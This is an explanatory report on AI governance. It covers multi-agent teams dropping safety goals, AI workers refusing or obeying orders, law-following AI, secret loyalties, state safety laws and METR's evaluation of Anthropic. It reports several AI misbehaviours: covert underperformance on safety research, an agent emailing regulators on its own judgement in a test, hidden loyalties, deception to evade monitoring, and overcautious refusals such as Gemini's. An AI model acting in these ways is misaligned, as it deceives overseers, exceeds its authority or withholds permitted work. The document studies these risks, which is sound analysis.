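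Srinivasan and colleagues gave each software task two explicit goals that no program could meet at the same time. In the sepsis task, the program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, the program had to treat at least 27 patients to meet the first goal, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The builders therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

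The table shows how many percentage points lower teams scored than single agents on safety, measured as the share of sepsis cases caught or of recommended articles that were true.

| Model | Sepsis treatment | News recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

The gap didn't shrink steadily as models became more capable. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on news recommendation and the largest on sepsis, so a company that had tested its team only on news recommendation, or had tested only the model on its own, would have had little warning of the gap on sepsis.

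Srinivasan and colleagues think the main reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else, as people often do. On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. An agent that sticks to its assigned part is usually doing what its developers want, but in these teams no agent was assigned to check the whole program.

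Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted statistically for 84 percent of the sepsis gap. This doesn't prove that they caused it, because the researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them. The researchers also used an AI model to identify the behaviours in the records. The model had to quote evidence, but it had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced which behaviours it identified. For news recommendation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, and that result wasn't statistically significant.

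Srinivasan and colleagues tried adding extra review. They had programmers check each other's work, assigned a separate reviewer to every programmer, and had the project manager review everything. None consistently closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the system as a whole.

Combining two other measures worked much better. The project manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought teams close to the level of a single agent, or above it, in every case except Opus 4.6 on news recommendation, where the team remained 8 points behind. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may respond differently.

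This remedy gives one agent a view of the whole problem and the power to act on it. It worked because the model already tended to put patients' safety ahead of cost when it worked alone. Giving the same authority to an agent that cared only about cost could have made the results worse. These experiments therefore don't test Drexler's central claim that a well-designed whole can be trustworthy even when its parts aren't. To test it, researchers would have to combine agents that behave badly on their own but fail in different ways, then compare the group with the best single agent.

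## The view that AI workers must themselves be trustworthy

Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy depended on a model that already behaved well on its own, and some writers make a similar point about institutions in general. People can rely on a bank or a ministry partly because some of its staff would refuse a bad order, resign over it or tell an outsider. If AI systems take over those jobs and do whatever the leadership asks, the institution loses this restraint, even though its name and rules stay the same. On this view, AI workers must themselves be trustworthy, at least enough to sometimes say no.

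### Officials who refuse

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, as did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. But the refusals showed the public that something was wrong, and within two weeks Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor.

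Refusal is a stronger check when an order needs many people, and it can work even if each of them usually obeys. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officials, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. All 20 obey only 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). If obedient AI replaces 15 of them, the order succeeds 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and if it replaces all 20, the order always succeeds.

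Real officials watch each other, and they may all comply if they are frightened or like-minded. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) accepts that ideologies have driven people to commit genocide. It claims only that even the worst governments have depended on people, which left people with some influence and meant a government that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse.

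Replacing staff can also make an institution's record weaker evidence of how it will behave. Suppose a tax office has treated citizens fairly for 30 years, partly because its clerks wouldn't open a journalist's file to please a minister. If AI replaces the clerks and opens any file the minister names, those 30 years are no longer good evidence about the office, much as customers in Tadelis's model can infer less from a firm's name after a sale they don't see. How much weaker the evidence becomes depends on what had kept the office honest. If it was mostly courts and auditors, and they are still there, replacing the clerks may change little.

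### Coups, henchmen and slow decline

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson also discusses this danger in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs willing soldiers and officials, but a leader needs far fewer of them if AI can do their work and is loyal to him alone. The researchers also worry that a developer could train secret loyalties into an AI system without the knowledge of the institution that uses it, and that a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems. They want AI to refuse to help with a coup, developers to search for hidden loyalties, and several parties to share access to powerful systems.

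O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, consider lawbreaking of all kinds, from online blackmail to political murder. They call an AI agent a "henchman" if it is loyal to the person it works for and breaks the law whenever doing so serves that person. Such an agent would often behave well, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could lead police to the drugs. It could therefore build up a good record that reveals little about how it behaves unobserved.

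Human officials also have reasons of their own to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under US federal law, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system running the prison did the same, he may have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a person in law, the state may be immune, and the medical staff believed the note. Congress could create a new right to sue, but money wouldn't restore his sight. O'Keefe and colleagues would rather have an AI warden that refuses to forge the note. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want someone to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before a government entrusts them with power.

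Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over their governments without anyone plotting or breaking the law. They argue that governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. They point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with AI might also need its citizens less. Elections could continue while ministers relied on AI to advise them and draft their laws. Paying everyone a public income would protect people from poverty, but it would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes or work.

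The comparison with oil isn't conclusive, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they suggest measuring how many decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in key sectors.

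Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the press adapt because people in them take intellectual risks and challenge the status quo through their relationships with one another. For instance, a junior reporter who doubts a story has to persuade her editor. If software writes and checks the story, that argument may never happen. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey think AI usually does this damage while working as intended. They call for rules to limit its spread. Their claim is very broad, since a court that uses AI only to transcribe hearings still has all its judges.

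| | What goes wrong | Would better AI workers prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | A small group seizes power | Often, if they refuse to help and have no secret loyalties |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | Officials and others use AI to break the law | Yes, where they put the law above their orders |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People lose influence because institutions stop needing them | Not by themselves |
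| Hartzog and Silbey | Institutions lose the disagreements that help them adapt | Probably not |

So only Davidson's group and O'Keefe's group support the view that trustworthy AI workers could take over the role of human staff. If Kulveit's group or Hartzog and Silbey are right, institutions need to keep people in important jobs however well the AI behaves.

### When people only review the work

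The AI company Anthropic has already handed much of its own work to its model Claude, which writes most of the company's code. But writing code is different from deciding what to build, and engineers who review the work can still object to a project.

However, reviewers can only object to what they have time to read. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day now reviews 4,500 lines a day written by AI. Reading them at ten lines a minute would take seven and a half hours. An engineer who would once have noticed a harmful instruction while carrying it out might now approve the resulting code without reading the harmful part.

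The engineers could ask another AI system to read the code for them, but then their ability to object would depend on what that system chose to show them. Kulveit and colleagues' concern would apply more directly if AI also led projects, because leading a project involves deciding what to do next. The amount of code Claude writes doesn't show how many orders a person could still block. A company that builds AI is also likely to adopt it sooner than a tax office or an army.

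### The case for obedient AI

Giving AI workers a conscience also has dangers. An official who refuses an order usually has to explain herself and may lose her job, which discourages frivolous refusals. If Bryson is right that the law can't deter AI, nothing similar would restrain an AI official. It wouldn't be held accountable for a bad decision, although its developer might be.

AI workers may also all make the same decision. Suppose 1,000 clerks in a benefits office each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly refusing to apply a lawful new policy. About ten refuse, and their colleagues do their work. If 1,000 copies of one model do the work, there could instead be a 1 percent chance that they all refuse and no one receives benefits.

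Human refusal is also harder to replace when AI workers share the same judgement. In the example of the illegal order, each of the 20 officials refused one time in ten, and together they stopped the order 88 percent of the time. If 20 copies of a model all made the same decision and refused one time in ten, they would stop it only 10 percent of the time. To restrain the leader as well as the officials did, the model would have to refuse 88 percent of the time.

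The source of an AI system's values also matters. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini image generator. Google had tried to make its images more diverse, but it portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Many critics concluded that AI companies were building their own politics into their products. If AI workers in a government acted on values like these, the developer's staff would gain influence over policy without being elected.

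Developers also need to be able to correct and switch off their systems. An AI that overrides orders it considers wrong might override an order to stop. O'Keefe and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know how to make advanced AI follow any set of constraints reliably. This is also a problem for people who want obedient AI, but an AI with wide freedom to act on its own judgement has more ways to go wrong.

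An AI system may also know very little about the situation it is judging. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4, after being told to act boldly, tried to email US regulators about falsified drug-trial data. The fraud was invented for a test. A human employee could have asked a colleague about the data.

These objections apply more to AI that takes action than to AI that only declines to act. If an AI clerk wrongly declines to process a claim, a manager can give the work to a person, as long as the office still employs people who know how to do it.

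### Obeying within the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents follow orders unless the orders are illegal. They think the law is a more legitimate source of limits than a company's values because elected representatives make it, and a more practical one because courts can settle disputes about what it means. Human agents already work under a similar rule. American soldiers, for instance, have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders.

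To make this possible, O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. This conflicts with the view of Bryson, who worried that companies would blame their AI. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users would still be responsible, and would also have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares the idea with existing categories in Spanish law and examines whether it is technically feasible. One difficulty is that an agent might obey the law during a test and break it later.

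The proposal works best in clear cases, where any sensible reading of the law would forbid the act. In one such case, a scenario O'Keefe and colleagues set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election opponent, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

Other cases are much harder. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might act on an eccentric conclusion, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that this could destabilise the legal system. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind a government never come before a court. Its prediction would also have to leave out anything it could do to influence the case, such as bribing the judge.

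In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If AI agents had to accept them, a president could declare an illegal order legal and the agents would carry it out. But if the agents could reject them, an AI system's reading of the law would outrank an elected official's. A single judge might also change the behaviour of every agent in the country with one ruling. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges could hear such disputes.

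Law-following AI would also carry out cruel orders that are legal, and a leader who controls the legislature can make more cruel orders legal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI may need to reason about ethics too, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to develop. In August 2025 more than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without claiming a consensus.

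### Refusing openly

A narrower proposal would let AI decline work it objects to, even if the work is legal, but require it to say that it is declining and take no further action. The person who gave the order could then argue, find someone else or reconsider.

The alternative is to pretend to cooperate. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), a report by OpenAI, describes a model that sometimes did poor work on safety research without saying so. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes the report at length. A manager who isn't told that the work is poor gets neither the result nor a warning, and may conclude that the task can't be done. Once she knows that this happens, she also has reason to doubt honest work.

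People living under dictatorships have sometimes resisted by working slowly or losing files, and many of us admire them for it. They hid their resistance because the regime could have imprisoned them. An AI system can't be imprisoned for refusing openly, so it doesn't have that excuse for secrecy, though a developer might retrain it to stop refusing.

Open refusal is a weak barrier if a replacement is easy to find. Nixon had to go through two officials before a third obeyed, and the public noticed. A leader whose AI refuses might switch to a different model in an afternoon without anyone outside the office hearing of it. Refusal would then stop him only if every model available to him refused. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposals would help if somebody enforced them against the leader. They would bar a government from using agents that had not passed a test of whether they follow the law, and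 would void any official action by an untested agent.

He could also divide the order into harmless-looking parts. In the campaign bus scenario, one agent could look up the senator's travel plans while another searched for flaws in the bus's software, and neither would have a reason to refuse. Shen and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can happen without a plot, since their AI organisations lost ethical limits when they divided up the work. Human staff can talk to each other and work out what they are part of. AI workers would need a way to do the same, or at least one of them would need to see the whole plan.

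### Reporting to several people

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson discussed AI that would follow the law and company rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such reports would make it harder to secretly replace a model that refused instructions. The reports would have to go to more than one person, because a chief executive who controlled the only channel could ignore every report about himself. A company's AI could report to the board and a regulator as well as to the chief executive.

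False alarms could make such a system useless. Suppose an AI bookkeeper examines a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It reports 90 percent of the fraudulent payments and 0.1 percent of the honest ones. The investigators receive 90 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly 92 percent of the people they question have done nothing wrong. After a few months, they may stop reading the reports carefully. Limiting the system to serious matters, such as an attempt to disable an army's safeguards, would reduce the number of reports, but most might still be false because serious wrongdoing is also rarer.

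Reporting also reduces privacy. O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following AI to reduce the need for surveillance because the state would have less reason to investigate it. An AI assistant that reports on the people it works with would have the opposite effect. Employees might stop using it for anything sensitive. It might also crowd out human reporting if some employees assume the AI will speak up for them.

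Neither refusal nor reporting protects an institution against secret loyalties. An AI system with a hidden loyalty to one person could refuse everyone else's illegal orders, report them promptly and earn a reputation for integrity. It would behave differently only when that person asked for something. The institution couldn't detect the loyalty from the system's daily work, so it would have to rely on the company that trained the system, or on someone with enough access to examine the training.

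## Can outsiders check the companies that make AI?

An AI company controls most of the information outsiders would want about it, including how it trains its models, how its unreleased models behave, and whether it skipped a test to meet a release date. In Lie-Panis's account, a chain of guardians can end with one whose conduct is easy to see. Trusting a company instead of its models therefore helps only if the company is easier to watch than the models.

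The history of web certificates suggests that a good check requires a checker who doesn't depend on the company, a way to discover failures before they do much harm, and someone who can penalize the company for them. In 2026, American states, outside evaluators, public critics and one very large customer all put pressure on AI companies, but none of them met all three requirements.

### Three state laws

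President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so states have written most of the binding American rules. The first, California's SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

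Such a company must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Roughly, these are risks that a single incident involving its model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

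New York and Illinois copied much of this. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical frameworks and reports. The laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
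| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The public can read the frameworks and the reports on new models, but the state keeps some of the most useful information confidential. California's law, in the copy posted by the law firm Sidley, provides for developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It exempts these summaries, incident reports and employees' reports from the state's public records law. A Californian who wants to know about an unreleased model has to trust the state's Office of Emergency Services to read the summary and act on it.

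Incident reports also depend on what the company notices. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that one of New York's categories covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to cause it. Suppose two companies each have ten such incidents. One monitors its models closely and catches eight, while the other catches two. The careful company files four times as many reports and looks more dangerous. New York will let members of the public report incidents too, but they can't see what happens inside a company's systems.

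The penalties are small. A company with revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than a day. Suppose it could gain $20 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model a month early, and the state would catch it one time in ten. The fine would have to be at least $200 million to deter it. A state could count several violations in one episode, and bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the New York or Illinois law, so the people the company harmed couldn't sue under either one.

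New York has gone furthest in creating a regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules as well as receive reports. The office could tighten the requirements as it learns, which a fixed list of duties wouldn't allow.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

California's legislators considered requiring outside audits, but Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* reports that the final law left them out. Illinois became the first state to require them. A company's first audit is due to begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

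MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains that the auditors must check whether the company follows its own framework and whether its internal controls work, and must report any material gaps. They may not have a financial interest in the company. According to the software vendor Carahsoft's overview of the law, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

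This would reveal some things that outsiders now have to take on trust. If a company promises in its framework to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, an auditor can ask for the test records. But each company writes its own framework, so one that promises only to "consider" the test results will find it easier to pass its audit than one that promises to halt a release when a model fails. A company can also weaken a promise it no longer wants to keep, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

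The company also chooses the auditor. This is a weaker conflict of interest than Boeing's employees had when they certified Boeing's planes, but it resembles Shapiro's example of accountants who could lose an important client by writing an honest report. Illinois could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself. The state may also end up relying on the federal government. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that a company may be able to satisfy parts of the law by complying with federal requirements that are at least as strict. If the federal government doesn't enforce those requirements, those parts of the law won't provide a real check on the company.

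### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can study an AI company without a law requiring it if the company agrees. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix a model's problems.

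METR had access to test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, data on how the company trained them, and staff surveys. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's account of about 15 interviews with staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic also held back a few pieces of information it considered too sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

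METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it considered that number very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because people had answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. It saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times as more data arrived.

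These findings also expose weaknesses in the state laws. If models are improving faster for reasons other than computing power, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss more of the capable ones. And at twice the old pace, models improve as much in the year between audits as they used to in two years.

Outsiders could hardly have reached METR's conclusion on their own. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed apart from one jump. The data on unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

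### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose both the removal and whether those conclusions depended on the missing material, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same data might have reached a different estimate.

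Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the danger METR was worried about.

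That argument is reasonable, but it also suits the company, because the same details are worth money to its rivals. An outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction. Redactions aren't always this heavy. In METR's earlier pilot study of four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. That study looked at the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, while the later one looked at how Anthropic makes progress, which is presumably worth more to competitors.

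METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models, which included a section on automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3.

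METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed, so it is unclear whether METR's review influenced the decision.

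Anthropic had run its own check on the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave one of its models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out, misrepresented or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened by acknowledging the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review Anthropic's work. Mythos 5 could search far more documents in that time than a person could, but Anthropic had trained it and chosen what it could read.

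Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, intended to represent the public interest in how the company is run. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

### How independent an invited evaluator can be

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It has also been willing to criticise these companies. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access after that, which is some evidence that the criticism didn't damage the relationship.

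Anthropic still grants this access voluntarily. METR can't fine Anthropic or delay a model, and it has no legal right to return. A company that lets evaluators in also exposes itself to criticism that a more secretive rival avoids. Readers now know that Anthropic's August report understated its acceleration, but not whether a similar investigation at another company would find something worse.

In October 2026 Anthropic began a closer arrangement with METR, separate from the November assessment. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.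 METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. The company plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval. When outsiders have reviewed a model, it matters which tier they were in, because an evaluator who needs permission may have found a problem and been unable to report it.

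Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. It presents deep access as a way for companies to be accountable without releasing information that could help criminals or competitors. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its inspectors or dismiss them.

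### Proposals for better audits

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR has proposed that developers in such work allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would matter most when employees know about a problem that the documents don't mention, because few people will criticise their employer in front of a manager.

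Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks talk of auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI has no settled standards like those accountants use to check a company's books, because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could confirm that a company had run such a test correctly and still know little about how dangerous the model is.

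Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence, so that many researchers can argue about it and develop standards. This conflicts with McCandlish's defence of redactions, but less than it first appears to. Details of a more efficient training method could speed up a competitor, but a record of how a model behaved when nothing indicated that it was being watched would help much less. That record is also closer to the kind of evidence Cotra has in mind. The hardest cases are measurements like METR's, where the danger is the speed itself and the best evidence of that speed may also show how to achieve it.

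One way round this is to let more people read the full report without publishing it. thezvi suggests that Congress obtain METR's full report, which ran to about 100 pages, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then compare the public version with the full one and question the company's staff under oath. Everyone else would have to trust the legislators' account, so the regress problem would remain, although voters can at least remove legislators.

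### Promises and what it costs to change them

A published promise lets outsiders catch a company breaking it, even without access to its computers. In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone while less careful competitors carried on would not make the world safer.

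thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, examined the new version and concluded that "the central principle is trust", since Anthropic can change the contents at any time. He expected the policy to influence the company but saw little in it that would bind it. In the terms of Kreps's model, such a promise is worth as much as the company's reputation would suffer from breaking it. State law adds a little to this, because California can fine a company that doesn't follow its published framework. But that also gives companies a reason to promise less.

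On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress in AI, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The critics were independent of Anthropic, and anyone could verify the failure they pointed to because both versions of the policy were public. The only penalty they could impose was embarrassment, although that can cost a company a lot of money when it is preparing to sell shares.

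Anthropic responds to such criticism by saying that it has asked the whole industry to slow down and has begun to do so itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research.

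The delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a race, but smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Outsiders also can't easily confirm the delay, because they will see when a model comes out but not when its training began or how much preparatory work went on in the meantime. METR's staff inside the company might be able to check, which would make the announcement more valuable than the same one from a company with no evaluators.

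### The Pentagon as a customer

Customers can discipline a company by leaving, and few have as much power as the US Department of Defense. Its dispute with Anthropic began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from defence work.

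The government argued that Anthropic's continuing influence over its models was itself a security risk. An ordinary weapon doesn't change after delivery unless its owner changes it, but an AI company keeps training its models and decides what each new version will refuse to do. A commander might find that the software no longer worked for a mission the company disliked. Anthropic replied in court filings that it couldn't log in to military systems to alter or disable a model already in use there. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its views.

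The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about the company's influence. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

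The Pentagon is independent of Anthropic, and its sanction could cost the company far more than a $1 million fine. But it imposed the sanction because Anthropic wanted limits on how the military used its model, not because the model had harmed anyone. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and customers check whether a product serves their own needs. People whom the military might use Claude to watch could reasonably prefer the restrictions that the Pentagon rejected.

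The Pentagon worried about the influence an AI company keeps over its models, but that influence also lets outsiders hold the company responsible for them. A regulator can order Anthropic to fix a dangerous flaw in Claude as long as Anthropic can retrain it. If the government ran a copy that Anthropic could no longer change, officials would have to find and fix such flaws themselves, and outsiders would have to check the Pentagon instead of Anthropic.
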